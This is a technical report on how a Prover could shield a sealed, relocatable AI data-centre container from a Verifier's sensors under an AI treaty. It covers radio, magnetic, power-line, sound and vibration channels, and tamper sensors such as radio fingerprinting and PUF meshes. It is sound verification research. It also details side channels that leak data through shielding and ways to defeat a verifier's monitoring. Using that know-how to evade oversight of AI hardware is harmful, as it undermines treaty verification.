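skin depth = √(resistivity ÷ (π × frequency × permeability))

Resistivity measures how poorly the metal conducts electricity, and permeability measures how strongly it responds to a magnetic field. The higher the frequency, the thinner the layer of metal that stops the wave.

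The table applies the formula to the steel walls of a shipping container, which are about 2 millimetres thick, using a resistivity of 0.15 millionths of an ohm-metre. It lists permeability relative to that of empty space.

| Frequency | Typical source | Permeability assumed | Skin depth | Absorption in 2 mm of steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MHz | Mobile phones | 1 | 0.007 mm | about 2,500 dB |
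| 10 kHz | Lightning | 100 | 0.195 mm | 89 dB |
| 50 Hz | Mains wiring | 100 | 2.8 mm | 6 dB |
| 1 Hz | Slow magnetic disturbances | 100 | 19.5 mm | 0.9 dB |

The permeability of 1 at 800 MHz is a cautious choice, since steel loses most of its magnetic response at such frequencies. It gives a skin depth of about 7 micrometres, the same as in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on technical governance. A loss of 2,500 dB has no practical meaning, because no instrument could detect the signal left after a loss of 250 dB. At 50 Hz, the wall only halves the field. Many steels have a permeability above 100, which helps somewhat. With a permeability of 1,000, absorption at 50 Hz would be 20 dB.

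Reflection does little to make up the difference, because it mainly blocks the electric part of a low-frequency field and lets the magnetic part through. Currents circulating around the whole box also weaken the field outside it, by a few decibels at 50 Hz if the seams conduct well and by almost nothing at 1 Hz.

A Prover that wants to keep out low-frequency magnetic fields needs a different metal, such as mu-metal, an alloy of nickel and iron. Mu-metal can have a relative permeability of 20,000 or more, and 2 millimetres of it would absorb about 45 dB at 50 Hz. Hospitals and laboratories line rooms with it to measure the brain's faint magnetic fields. However, it is expensive and loses much of its permeability when bent or knocked, which makes it a poor material for a box that travels on lorries.

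Experiments confirm that slow magnetic signals pass through shields that block radio. MIRI cites several that tried to send data through metal. In ODINI, researchers varied the load on a computer's processor to change its magnetic field, and received 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres through a Faraday cage, a closed metal enclosure that blocks radio. MAGNETO achieved 5 bits per second at 12.5 centimetres through a shielded bag. In a third experiment, purpose-built coils sent 100 bits per second through a millimetre of aluminium. In 2019, Guo and Sun measured how a magnetic field passes through a centimetre of copper. The field came through at a nearly constant strength below 200 Hz, and had vanished by 100 kHz. The loss at 100 kHz fits the formula, since a centimetre of copper is about 48 skin depths thick at that frequency.

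These signals travelled outwards, but a shield works about equally well in both directions. Their short range matters more, because the magnetic field of a small source falls with the cube of the distance. Moving the source from 1.5 metres to 1.5 kilometres away weakens the field by 180 dB, so a Verifier could not signal to a hidden container with a coil in the next province. The slowly changing fields that matter come from sources that are either very large or already close by, such as power lines, transformers, lightning and magnetic storms. The Earth's steady field also passes through the walls. Its strength ranges from about 25 microteslas over parts of South America to more than 60 near the poles, so a sensor that recorded it would give a rough hint of position. The container's steel and the currents feeding the chips would distort the reading, however.

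### Doors, vents and pipes

Radio waves enter a shielded room through its openings, not through the steel itself. The leakage depends on an opening's longest dimension, so a narrow crack can be worse than a round hole. The wave makes currents flow along the wall, and a crack across their path forces them to go around it, which makes the crack radiate like an antenna. A common rule of thumb puts the attenuation of a slot, in decibels, at 20 × log₁₀(wavelength ÷ twice the slot's length). At 800 MHz the wavelength is 37.5 centimetres, so a 1-centimetre crack reduces the attenuation of a shield of any thickness to about 25 dB, and a 19-centimetre crack reduces it to zero.

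The doors of an ordinary shipping container close on rubber seals, which do not conduct electricity and so leave a gap in the shielding beside each door. The gap is about as tall as the container, roughly 2.4 metres. FM radio has a wavelength of about 3 metres, so it passes through such a gap almost freely.

Builders of shielded rooms close the gap around the door with springy metal contacts. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026), a guide specification for US military buildings from the Navy's engineering command, describes a door with a brass blade along its edge, which slides between two rows of beryllium-copper fingers in the frame. Such contacts wear, corrode and collect dust. Under the proposal, nobody may open a sealed AI container after the inspection, so its builders could weld the door shut or replace it with a continuously welded steel plate. This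 would eliminate the weakest part of most shielded rooms, though the builders would have to cut the container open for the next inspection.

Cooling air needs large openings, which are usually shielded with waveguides below cutoff. A metal tube carries a radio wave only if the tube is at least about half a wavelength wide. In a narrower tube the wave weakens quickly. If the tube is square, the wave loses roughly 27 dB over a length equal to the tube's width. A honeycomb panel made of many such small tubes lets air through and blocks radio. With cells 1 centimetre wide, a panel 4 centimetres deep is enough to weaken signals by 100 dB at frequencies well below 15 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second).

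The US Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1999) sets rules for such openings in transportable systems, so it is the closest existing standard to the container's case. It covers command and communications equipment that must survive the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Each tube in a vent must block everything below 1.5 GHz and weaken a 1 GHz signal by at least 80 dB. A square tube 10 centimetres wide just meets the first condition and must be about 40 centimetres long to meet the second.

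The same rules apply to pipes, but coolant makes them harder to satisfy. Radio waves are about nine times shorter in water than in air, so a pipe full of water must be nine times narrower to block the same frequencies. Under the 1.5 GHz rule, an empty round pipe could be almost 12 centimetres wide, but a full one only about 1.3. A designer who needs more flow can use a bundle of narrow pipes. Because water also conducts electricity slightly, MIRI suggests connecting both the pipe and the water to the enclosure's wall to drain off any voltage they carry. The alternative it suggests is to let the water fall through open air inside a tank, so that no continuous column crosses the boundary.

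The data connection is the easiest part to shield. Optical fibre is glass and carries no electric current, so it can enter through a thin metal tube without a filter. The cable must contain no metal, because a single wire through the tube would carry in signals at every frequency the tube is meant to block. At least for the last stretch, this rules out the steel-armoured cables that armies might otherwise prefer outdoors.

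### The power cable

The opening for the power cable is the hardest to protect, because the cable has to be a thick conductor. The part outside the container acts as an antenna, and an untreated cable carries any signals it picks up through the wall. It also carries in signals from the electricity grid, which no wall could stop.

A power filter is a set of coils and capacitors that passes slow alternating current and diverts faster signals to the enclosure's wall. The US National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), written for rooms that must not leak secrets, requires 100 dB of isolation on every power line from 1 kHz to 10 GHz and limits the loss of supply voltage to 2 per cent. A filter that meets both requirements lets the 50 or 60 Hz mains current through almost unchanged, along with all the small fluctuations that a Verifier could compare with its own recordings.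 According to MIRI, commercial filters of this grade typically also let through some signals in the kilohertz range.

The requirement does not cover signals between 50 Hz and 1 kHz, some of which are regional. Electricity companies in parts of Europe, Australia and New Zealand switch street lamps and water heaters by sending tones over the mains, many at a few hundred hertz, and neighbouring companies often use different tones. A power sensor behind a good filter could still record these tones.

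Shielding that protects against a nuclear pulse is not enough to conceal a data centre's location. The Department of Defense's test injects a 500-ampere pulse into a power wire outside the enclosure and allows up to 10 amperes inside. That protects the computers well enough to keep them running, but a power sensor would easily register a 10-ampere spike and its time.

A double-conversion supply goes further than a filter. It turns the incoming alternating current into direct current, stores some energy in a battery, and generates new alternating current with its own timing. In principle, none of the jitter in the grid's frequency reaches the output, but many of these supplies deliberately keep their output in step with the grid so that they can switch over to it smoothly if the electronics fail. The Prover has to turn that feature off, or the container's sensors will still record the grid's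 frequency. The Prover also has to make sure that the Verifier's power sensor measures the new current and not the incoming one. The simplest way is to put the supply outside the sealed container, where the Prover can choose and test it alone. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of the grid's jitter remains after such a conversion.

The last option is to disconnect from the grid and run on a generator, which the Department of Defense already requires transportable systems to be able to do. Powering a container that draws 100 kilowatts takes roughly 650 litres of diesel a day, and the tankers that deliver it may be visible in satellite images.

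| Equipment | What it removes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Power filter | Radio signals and most others above a few kHz | Mains frequency and its jitter, voltage dips, switching tones |
| Double-conversion supply | Mains frequency, if the output runs independently; dips and short power cuts | Long power cuts, and an unknown trace of the grid's jitter |
| Generator without a grid connection | Everything that arrives through the grid cable | The generator's own frequency, and mains hum that enters through the walls |

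The last entry concerns the slow magnetic fields from the previous calculation. A container on a base stands near grid cables and transformers, and its walls only halve their 50 Hz magnetic field. A sensitive magnetic sensor inside the container could therefore record the grid's frequency even if the container has no connection to the grid. A generator running at the same nominal frequency would help to mask this signal, but a 60 Hz generator in Europe would leave the 50 Hz signal unmasked.

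### Required and measured attenuation

Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide by an American maker of shielded doors, has a table of the shielding levels that the main standards require, along with the default values from NAVFAC's guide.

| Standard | Magnetic fields | Radio waves |
|---|---|---|
| NSA 94-106 | 20 dB at 1 kHz, 56 dB at 10 kHz, 90 dB at 100 kHz, 100 dB at 1 MHz | 100 dB from 100 MHz to 10 GHz |
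| MIL-STD-188-125-1 (nuclear pulse, fixed sites) | 20 dB at 10 kHz, 70 dB at 20 MHz | 80 dB from 20 MHz to 1 GHz |
| NAVFAC guide, default values | 20 dB at 14 kHz, rising to 100 dB at 1 MHz | 100 dB up to 1 GHz |
| IEEE 299 | The owner chooses | The owner chooses |

IEEE 299 describes how to test shielding but doesn't set a required level of shielding. Its normal range starts at 9 kHz, but an optional extension goes down to 50 Hz. A Prover worried about mains hum could order an IEEE 299 test with this extension, whereas a certificate under the NSA specification doesn't cover frequencies below 1 kHz.

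At 10 kHz, 2 millimetres of steel could absorb 89 dB, much more than the required magnetic attenuation, so making the walls thicker for radio shielding would waste money. NAVFAC's default is 3.4 millimetres, and it warns designers that thin sheet can warp or burn through during welding, so attenuation is not the only reason for the thickness. The joints limit the finished room's attenuation. The NSA has its testers measure around the entire door frame and at every duct, filter and accessible joint, and the lowest reading counts as the attenuation of the whole enclosure.

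Measured shielding varies widely between finished rooms. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, an article in the engineering trade magazine *In Compliance*, compares two facilities for classified work. One followed the NSA specification. The other had metal foil inside ordinary plasterboard walls, along with shielded doors, power filters and treated pipes and ducts. Between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, the first attenuated radio waves by at least 55 dB more on average than the second did at comparable frequencies, and by up to 80 dB more at some points. The article attributes the difference to the windows, the foil, and the many screws and rods that pierced it. Two facilities are a small sample, and a steel container has no plasterboard that needs screws through the shield, but the comparison shows that filters and special doors are weak evidence of good shielding by themselves.

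For doors alone, Krieger reports shielding of at least 30 dB against magnetic fields at 1 kHz and more than 60 dB against radio waves up to 18 GHz, and says that independent laboratories measured these values. Krieger sells the doors, but its 1 kHz figure is plausible because it is close to what the skin-depth formula gives for 2 millimetres of steel.

Krieger expects more than 120 dB of attenuation from a new welded enclosure, 100 dB from one made of bolted panels and 50 dB from foil, but warns that all of them degrade with age. The NSA asks that an enclosure keep working for five years without its bolts being retightened. A container is under more strain than a room because every journey shakes its seams, and the Prover cannot repair the inner side without breaking the seal. However, the Prover can put the container inside a second shield that the Verifier never sees, such as a steel shed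 or an underground garage. This would add attenuation, and workers could maintain it freely.

The data centres now on sale would need rebuilding to shield them against electromagnetic signals. Armag's *How to "SCIF" a Modular Data Center* says that typical modular data centres have steel frames and insulated metal panels but no radio shielding. To convert one, workers often have to strip out the existing walls, take the equipment offline and replace the doors. Armag has a commercial interest here because it builds shielded modules from scratch, but its list of what is missing agrees with the military standards. A designer could include every item on the list before the first joint inspection.

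### MIRI's survey of side channels

MIRI's May 2026 survey is the most detailed recent work on shielding AI hardware under an international agreement. MIRI considers a case in which a Verifier taps the optical cables of an AI cluster to check what the chips are doing. A cheating Prover could hide a transmitter in a server and send data by a route that bypasses the taps, known as a side channel. MIRI asks whether a Verifier can close enough side channels to make cheating unattractive.

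The survey considers several channels, including radio and light; hidden optical fibre; sound in air, solids and cooling water; electrical signals in power lines and coolant; and someone carrying a storage device through the door. Some of these channels are fast even without special hardware. In the BitJabber experiment, researchers made ordinary computer memory emit radio signals that carried 300,000 bits per second at close range and 100,000 through a 15-centimetre concrete wall.

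MIRI relies on a theorem of information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits how much data a noisy channel can carry:

bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

MIRI's design limits the rate at which data could leak by both weakening the signal and adding noise. Sheet metal surrounds a group of eight racks, and every duct through it has at least two right-angled bends. Inside, a jammer fills the radio spectrum with noise. An antenna behind the jammer is used to detect forbidden signals, either while the jammer briefly pauses or by subtracting the noise, which the Verifier knows because its own equipment generates it. Filters and more noise protect the power cables, air gaps interrupt the paths for vibration, and inspectors open a random sample of servers to look for hidden transmitters. Limiting a 1 GHz-wide channel to 1,000 bits per second requires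 the signal to be about 62 dB weaker than the noise, which MIRI considers achievable without NSA-grade walls.

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price at $4 million each, but labels the estimate "work in progress". The power filters are probably the largest expense, and their price is uncertain because manufacturers now build them mostly by hand and to order. The steel for the walls would cost only a few hundred dollars. The total assumes mass production and leaves out guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. The survey is based on three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build and attack a prototype first.

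This price does not apply to a Prover that wants to hide its container, because MIRI addresses a different problem. There, the Verifier checks the walls because the Prover might send data out. A Prover hiding its container needs protection from outside signals that come in and reach the Verifier's own sensors. The acceptable leak is also many orders of magnitude smaller. MIRI tolerates a few thousand bits per second, since at 5,000 bits per second the Prover would need more than three years to move a model of 70 billion parameters. The same channel could carry a position, which takes only tens of bits, in about a hundredth of a second.

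MIRI leaves magnetic and thermal channels out of its defences because they are too slow to leak a model. But even ODINI's 40 bits per second could transmit the container's position in a second or two. The cheap enclosure is weakest against the signals the container most needs to block.

Some of the hardware would still serve both purposes. A metal wall blocks forbidden transmissions from inside and broadcast signals from outside, so each party has a reason to want it and they could share the cost. The jammer is harder to share because a Verifier that knows the jamming noise can subtract it from the sensor readings and uncover any outside signal beneath it. The noise would therefore hide the container's location only if the Prover generated it and kept it secret. The Verifier would then have to accept a device in the container that could also drown out evidence of tampering.

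### Stronger signals and repeated signals

Shielding weakens a signal but does not change its arrival time, which is all that multilateration uses. A slow magnetic field does take a few milliseconds to pass through a steel wall, but this delay is the same for every event, so the Verifier can remove it as it would a constant error in the clock's setting.

A Verifier can compensate for the signal strength lost to shielding by transmitting with more power or from closer. Raising a transmitter's power from 1 watt to 1 megawatt gains 60 dB, and moving it ten times closer gains 20 dB. Making up for 100 dB by moving closer would require bringing the transmitter from 100 kilometres away to within a metre of the container, which a Verifier could do only if it already knew the container's location.

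The other way is to repeat a weak signal many times. Suppose the Verifier sends identical pulses at exactly regular intervals. It then cuts the sensor readings into pieces as long as one interval and averages them. The pulse sits at the same point in every piece, so it keeps its full size in the average. Random noise partly cancels out, and its power falls in proportion to the number of pieces. For n repeats, the signal gains on the noise by

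gain in dB = 10 × log₁₀(n)

The NSA requires 20 dB of shielding against magnetic fields at 1 kHz, which the Verifier could offset by repeating a pulse 100 times. At one pulse a second, this would take less than two minutes. Offsetting the 56 dB required at 10 kHz would take about 400,000 pulses, or four and a half days at the same rate. Offsetting 100 dB would take ten billion pulses, or 317 years at one pulse a second and nearly four months at a thousand a second.

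These calculations assume that the sensor records the wave itself. Many radio sensors record only the power they receive. Averaging then gains half as many decibels, so even 56 dB would take more than a hundred billion repeats. The container's clock must also stay steady enough for the pieces to line up. If the sensor rounds its readings to coarse steps, a weak pulse disappears unless enough noise pushes the readings back and forth across a step. The fans and chips in a container probably supply that noise.

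Radio shielding of 80 to 100 dB should therefore protect well against a Verifier with ordinary means, as long as the seams stay tight. Low-frequency signals are harder to hide, because the shield is weak there and sensors commonly record the wave itself. Mains hum is the worst case, since it never stops and the Verifier doesn't need to transmit anything. A container's steel walls reduce the hum by 6 dB, which the Verifier can offset by averaging over a recording only four times as long.

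## Shielding against sound and ground vibration, and choosing less sensitive sensors

Steel blocks radio waves far better than sound, and it does not stop vibration coming up through the floor. Harack and colleagues recommend acoustic shielding because their list of possible tamper sensors includes microphones and accelerometers, which would record thunder or a quarry blast. Textbook formulas can roughly estimate how much shielding could help, but a real container, with its vents and joints, would probably do worse than they predict.

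### Keeping out sound

Sound that reaches a wall pushes it back and forth, and the moving wall then pushes the air on the other side. A heavy wall moves less than a light one. Any wall also moves less when the pressure changes direction quickly, so high notes lose more than low ones. Acousticians call this the mass law:

loss in dB ≈ 20 × log₁₀(mass per square metre × frequency) − 47

The mass is in kilograms and the frequency in hertz (Hz). Doubling either adds 6 dB. The table applies the formula to a container's 2-millimetre steel, which weighs 15.7 kilograms per square metre, and to a 20-centimetre concrete wall, which weighs about 480.

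| Frequency | Typical source | 2 mm of steel | 20 cm of concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | Speech, the crack of nearby thunder | 37 dB | 67 dB |
| 100 Hz | The rumble of thunder, humming transformers | 17 dB | 47 dB |
| 10 Hz | Large explosions | 0 dB | 27 dB |
| 1 Hz | Very large or distant explosions | 0 dB | 7 dB |

For steel at 10 Hz the formula gives −3 dB, which means the wall offers no protection. A sealed steel box would do somewhat better, because at very low frequencies the stiffness of the walls matters more than their weight. But an air-cooled container has large vents, and slow pressure changes pass straight through them. If vents make up 1 per cent of the surface and sound passes freely through them, the box cannot weaken sound by more than 20 dB, however heavy its walls are.

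Bends in the air ducts help only at high frequencies. MIRI estimates that a single metal panel weakens ultrasound by about 88 dB and that each right-angle turn in a duct weakens it by another 15 to 25 dB. That ultrasound has a wavelength of less than a centimetre, but sound at 10 Hz has a wavelength of 34 metres and passes through a bent duct almost as easily as through a straight one. Liquid cooling could make the vents unnecessary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of tamper-resistant hardware for AI chips, suggests a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary.

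Making the container's walls heavy enough to block low-frequency sound is not practical. To weaken sound at 10 Hz by 37 dB, they would have to weigh 1,570 kilograms per square metre, as much as steel 20 centimetres thick. A 20-foot container would then weigh about 115 tonnes, but the usual limit for a loaded one is about 30 tonnes. The Prover would do better to park the container in a concrete building or underground.

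Server noise also helps hide outside sounds, since a server room commonly reaches 80 dB or more. If distant thunder arrives at 60 dB and loses 17 dB in the wall, it is much quieter than the fans. But most fan noise has a higher pitch than thunder, so the Verifier can filter much of it out of a recording. Fans hide even less of the infrasound from large explosions, which is too low for people to hear and can travel hundreds of kilometres.

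### Keeping out ground vibration

Engineers protect delicate equipment from a shaking floor by putting it on springs. If friction is small, the springs pass on this share of the movement:

transmitted share = 1 ÷ |1 − (f ÷ f₀)²|

Here f is the frequency of the shaking and f₀ is the natural frequency of the mount, at which the container would bob up and down after a single push. A mount with a natural frequency of 3 Hz passes on about 1 per cent of a 30 Hz vibration and 10 per cent of a 10 Hz one. Near 3 Hz it amplifies the shaking, and at 1 Hz the container moves about 13 per cent more than the ground.

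Waves from an earthquake thousands of kilometres away are mostly at 1 Hz or below, so this mount would not keep them out. It would reduce the higher-frequency part of the shaking from quarry blasts and small earthquakes within a few hundred kilometres. It would also remove much of the vibration from passing trains and heavy machinery, which a Verifier might otherwise use to recognise a particular base.

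Softer springs have a lower natural frequency, but they sag further under the load. A 3 Hz spring sags by 2.8 centimetres. Reducing a 1 Hz tremor to a tenth would take a natural frequency of 0.3 Hz, and an ordinary spring that soft would sag by 2.7 metres, more than the height of the container. Engineers can avoid the sag with special linkages, but the resulting mechanism is delicate and needs careful adjustment.

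LIGO, an American observatory that detects gravitational waves, shows how much equipment is needed to isolate an object from ground vibration below 1 Hz. It measures tiny movements of its mirrors, so the ground must not shake them. Each main mirror weighs 40 kilograms and hangs in a vacuum chamber at the bottom of a chain of four masses. The chain hangs from a platform whose actuators counteract any movement that its seismometers detect. Even so, strong earthquakes on the other side of the world regularly interrupt LIGO's observations, sometimes for hours.

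A Prover does not need isolation as good as LIGO's, because it only has to reduce a tremor below the level of the container's own vibration. But fans and pumps shake a container mostly at tens of hertz and above, so they would not mask an earthquake's low frequencies. The load is also much heavier than a LIGO mirror, at ten tonnes or more, and vibration can bypass the springs through stiff power cables and coolant pipes. MIRI suggests vibration isolators under server racks and a tank of falling water for the coolant, but these are meant to block ultrasound, which is far easier to stop than an earthquake. A platform that actively cancelled slow tremors might be feasible at a permanent site, but it would be much harder to build for a container that has to move every few weeks.

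### What a tamper sensor has to register

A concrete building or a sprung platform, like an outer radio shield, does not weaken tamper evidence, because anyone drilling into the container's wall is on the same side of the shielding as the sensors. The Prover and Verifier come into conflict when the Prover wants less sensitive sensors. Harack and colleagues hope that below a certain sensitivity a sensor would be useless for finding the container. The Verifier will object that a sensor too insensitive to detect distant tremors may also fail to detect drilling.

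A less sensitive accelerometer could be a compromise, because drills shake things much harder than distant earthquakes do. Power tool manufacturers in Europe publish the vibration at the handle, typically about 2.5 metres per second squared for drilling metal and two to four times that for an angle grinder. People barely notice an earthquake that shakes the ground at 0.01 metres per second squared. An accelerometer that ignored everything below 0.1 would miss almost all distant earthquakes, while the drill's vibration would still be 25 times the threshold. The comparison is rough, since a container's wall does not vibrate exactly as a drill's handle does and the vibration weakens at every joint on its way to the sensor. A patient intruder could also use a slow hand drill, or a laser, which barely shakes the wall.

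MIRI suggests making tampering more conspicuous by placing a plate of tempered glass under each server rack. The glass would shatter if a Prover tunnelled under the data centre and drilled up into the servers. A container lined with this glass would need only a crude sensor, perhaps a thin wire glued to each plate that would break when the plate does. The wire would not respond to thunder or distant tremors. However, the lining would have to withstand potholes, and nobody could replace a broken plate without opening the container.

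A false alarm can also help the Verifier find the container. If the agreement requires the Prover to bring a container in for reinspection after every alarm, a Verifier that can trigger an alarm with a distant explosion can force the container onto the road, where satellites may be able to follow it. This gives the Prover a second reason to want a high alarm threshold.

### Choosing the frequencies a sensor records

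Rock and air absorb high frequencies much faster than low ones, so only the low frequencies from a distant event, such as an earthquake, reach the container. A drill at the container's wall produces both high and low frequencies. A sensor that physically cannot record low frequencies might therefore detect drilling without detecting the earthquake.

For ground waves, seismologists describe the absorption with a number called Q, which is high for rock that absorbs little:

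loss in dB ≈ 27 × frequency × distance ÷ (Q × wave speed)

The table uses a Q of 200 and a wave speed of 3.5 kilometres per second, which is that of the slower earthquake waves. The values for air come from standard tables for 20 °C and 70 per cent humidity. None of the values include the further weakening caused by a wave spreading out.

| Frequency | Ground, 1 km | Ground, 100 km | Air, 1 km | Air, 10 km |
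|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | under 0.1 dB | 4 dB | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 100 Hz | 4 dB | 390 dB | 0.2 dB | 2 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 39 dB | over 1,000 dB | 5 dB | 50 dB |
| 8,000 Hz | 310 dB | over 1,000 dB | 77 dB | 770 dB |

Q varies widely by location. Loose soil can absorb ten times as much as the table assumes, and old, hard rock only a fifth as much. Even in hard rock, a 1,000 Hz vibration would lose more than 700 dB over 100 kilometres, so no earthquake at that distance could produce a usable signal at that frequency.

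Tampering with metal produces plenty of vibration at these frequencies and above. Factories monitor the wear of drills and milling cutters with sensors for acoustic emission, the ultrasonic vibration that metal gives off when it bends, cracks or chips. These sensors commonly work from tens of thousands of hertz up to about a million. Air absorbs more than 1 dB per metre at 50,000 Hz, so hardly any sound at such frequencies could reach them from more than a few hundred metres away.

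Steel, by contrast, carries ultrasound well. In an experiment that MIRI cites, Lawry and colleagues used ultrasound to send 17 million bits per second through 6 centimetres of steel. Another experiment, with 10 centimetres of fluid between two steel plates, reached only about 19,000 bits per second. Both experiments used sensors pressed against clean, flat metal with a coupling gel, and they measured data rates, not how well a sensor detects a drill. The results still suggest that a few sensors could cover each continuous panel, and that every gap between panels needs sensors on both sides.

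The sensor itself, or a filter in front of the digitiser, has to remove the low frequencies. Software that removes them later still receives the full recording, and the Prover would have to trust that nothing else in the system uses it. Taking fewer readings per second does not work either, because of aliasing, in which a fast vibration sampled slowly looks like a slow one, just as a spinning wheel can appear to turn slowly on film. If an accelerometer takes 10 readings a second, a mains hum of 50.02 Hz appears in its data as a wave of 0.02 Hz, and a hum of 50.03 Hz as one of 0.03 Hz. The Verifier could then recover the fluctuations of the mains frequency from a sensor that both sides thought too slow to record them. Filtering out everything above 5 Hz before sampling would prevent this, but it would also remove most of the evidence of drilling.

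Nearby events remain a problem for high-frequency sensors. The crack of close thunder contains frequencies of several thousand hertz. Air absorbs about 23 dB per kilometre at 4,000 Hz, so a microphone limited to frequencies above that would register thunder only from within a kilometre or two, instead of the usual 20. In much of central Europe, lightning strikes each square kilometre roughly once or twice a year, so a few strikes a year would land within a kilometre of the container. From each recording, the Verifier could infer that the container is very close to one of the strikes at that time. The microphone would thus give fewer but more precise clues than an ordinary one. An acoustic-emission sensor on the wall should miss most of even this nearby thunder.

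A less sensitive sensor would still detect rain. Every raindrop or hailstone that hits the steel roof produces a small burst of high-frequency vibration right at the container wall, so distance does not weaken it. Many countries publish weather radar maps every few minutes with a resolution of about a kilometre. A Verifier with a record of when rain fell on the container could compare it with those maps, much as Naumann and colleagues compared the output of solar panels with satellite images of cloud. The Prover can easily prevent this by putting the container under another roof.

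The cooling system is harder to deal with. Its fans make noise at both high and low frequencies, and they turn faster when the incoming air is warm. A sensor that records their pitch could therefore give the Verifier a record of the outside temperature. Running the fans at constant speed would prevent this but use more power. A strong tremor can also make a loose screw or panel rattle, which turns slow shaking into fast vibration inside the container.

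### Measuring the inside of the container

Some tamper sensors check whether anything inside the container has moved relative to everything else, instead of measuring the container's movement or sound, so a distant tremor scarcely affects them. A ground wave with a frequency of 1 Hz and a speed of 6 kilometres per second is 6 kilometres long, a thousand times the length of a small container, so both ends of the container move almost together. If the ground moves by a tenth of a millimetre, the distance between the two ends changes by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. A tremor may still make loose cables swing, but an intruder moves things much further.

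Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, built a sensor of this type in a steel container 6 metres long. They intended it for monitoring stored nuclear warheads, which they represented with empty steel drums. One antenna sends radio waves between 3 and 9 GHz, and a second antenna receives them after they reflect off the walls and drums. The signal strength at 100 frequencies forms a fingerprint of the room.

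A Prover could record the fingerprint once and replay it, so Tobisch and colleagues added twenty small motorised aluminium mirrors, each with 200 positions. During its only visit, the Verifier measures the fingerprint for a secret random selection of mirror settings. Later, it remotely sends the Prover one of those settings, and the Prover must turn the mirrors and return the fingerprint within a short time. The Verifier never uses a setting twice. It also sends random settings it has not measured, so the Prover cannot tell which answers it will check.

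Over four weeks, the fingerprint for a given setting stayed stable enough that moving one drum by about a millimetre took it outside its normal range. Moving a drum by 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it. Tobisch and colleagues did not try drilling through the wall, and they give no detection rate for intruders. They also examined whether a Prover could fake the answers. Simulating the radio waves in the container would be a problem about a thousand times larger than the biggest such calculations done on supercomputers, and the Prover would have only seconds to solve it. A neural network trained on about a million real measurements also failed to predict the answers well enough. By extrapolation, it would need about 11 million, which would take eight weeks of continuous measuring. An AI container would probably stay hidden for longer than that, so it would need more mirrors.

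The system needs no secret key that the Prover could steal from the hardware, which is an advantage over most of the proposals for AI chips. Tobisch and colleagues mention data centres as a possible use. They suggest preparing a container in a staging area and then installing it wherever the Prover chooses, which is close to what Harack and colleagues propose. But if moving one drum by a millimetre is enough to change the fingerprint, driving the container over rough roads could change it too, and the Verifier cannot visit the hidden site to measure a new one. The builders would have to fix every server and cable so firmly that nothing shifted on the way.

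Temperature and humidity also alter the fingerprint, but the test container stood indoors at a research institute. Outdoors, the readings might follow the weather closely enough for the Verifier to roughly estimate the temperature from them. Wind might also affect the readings by flexing the walls. Radio signals from outside are less of a concern because a well-made steel enclosure blocks these frequencies.

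### Radio sensing in a running server

Computers are noisier environments than drums. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested a simpler version without mirrors in a working Dell server. Two antennas inside the case measured the radio signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz in a quarter of a second. For ten days, a robot repeatedly pushed a metal needle 1 millimetre thick through holes in the lid to a depth of 4 centimetres, while the processors alternated between idling and full load.

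At first, normal variation partly hid the needle. Staat and colleagues therefore took 300 measurements without tampering before the test and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. They then set the alarm threshold just high enough that no undisturbed measurement exceeded it. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes. When a pair of radio chips costing less than $5 each replaced the laboratory instrument, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 holes.

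These rates slightly overstate how well the method works. Staat and colleagues chose the threshold from the same ten days of data, so the absence of false alarms in that period doesn't guarantee there would be none later. They also left out part of the server where the antennas had poor reception, and say that covering it would require more antennas. The method is also weak within a few centimetres of a metal wall, though this matters less in a container than in a server case because the chips can be placed further from the walls. All the needles tested were metal, and a plastic one carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect.

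The readings rose and fell with the load on the processors, which changed the processors' temperature by more than 20 °C. The Verifier would therefore learn something about the workload, and perhaps about the weather, from readings taken in a hidden container. The test did not cover humidity, outside vibration or mechanical shock, and Staat and colleagues say that designers must allow for all of these. They had no trouble with radio interference in a busy office building. A jammer strong enough to get through the metal case would set off the alarm. This protects the data but could give a hostile Verifier another way to cause a false alarm.

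In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) later improved the method by adding a panel that can electronically change how it reflects radio waves. They report that the panel made the system more sensitive and robust, but they still count environmental noise among the method's main challenges.

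### Walls with an electrical fingerprint

The most discreet alternative is to build the sensor into the wall and keep its readings there. Makers of cryptographic devices have long wrapped them in a fine mesh of conductors and measured the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes when somebody cuts a wire. The measurement needs battery power, because an intruder could otherwise wait until the power was off.

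*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a newer design that needs no battery. It relies on a physical unclonable function (PUF), a fingerprint that arises from tiny, uncontrollable differences in manufacturing. Here, the fingerprint is the set of capacitances between the electrodes in the mesh. When the device starts up, it measures these capacitances and uses them to compute the key that decrypts all its other secrets. Damage to the mesh changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer compute the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring such enclosures for AI chips, partly because they protect the hardware even while it is switched off.

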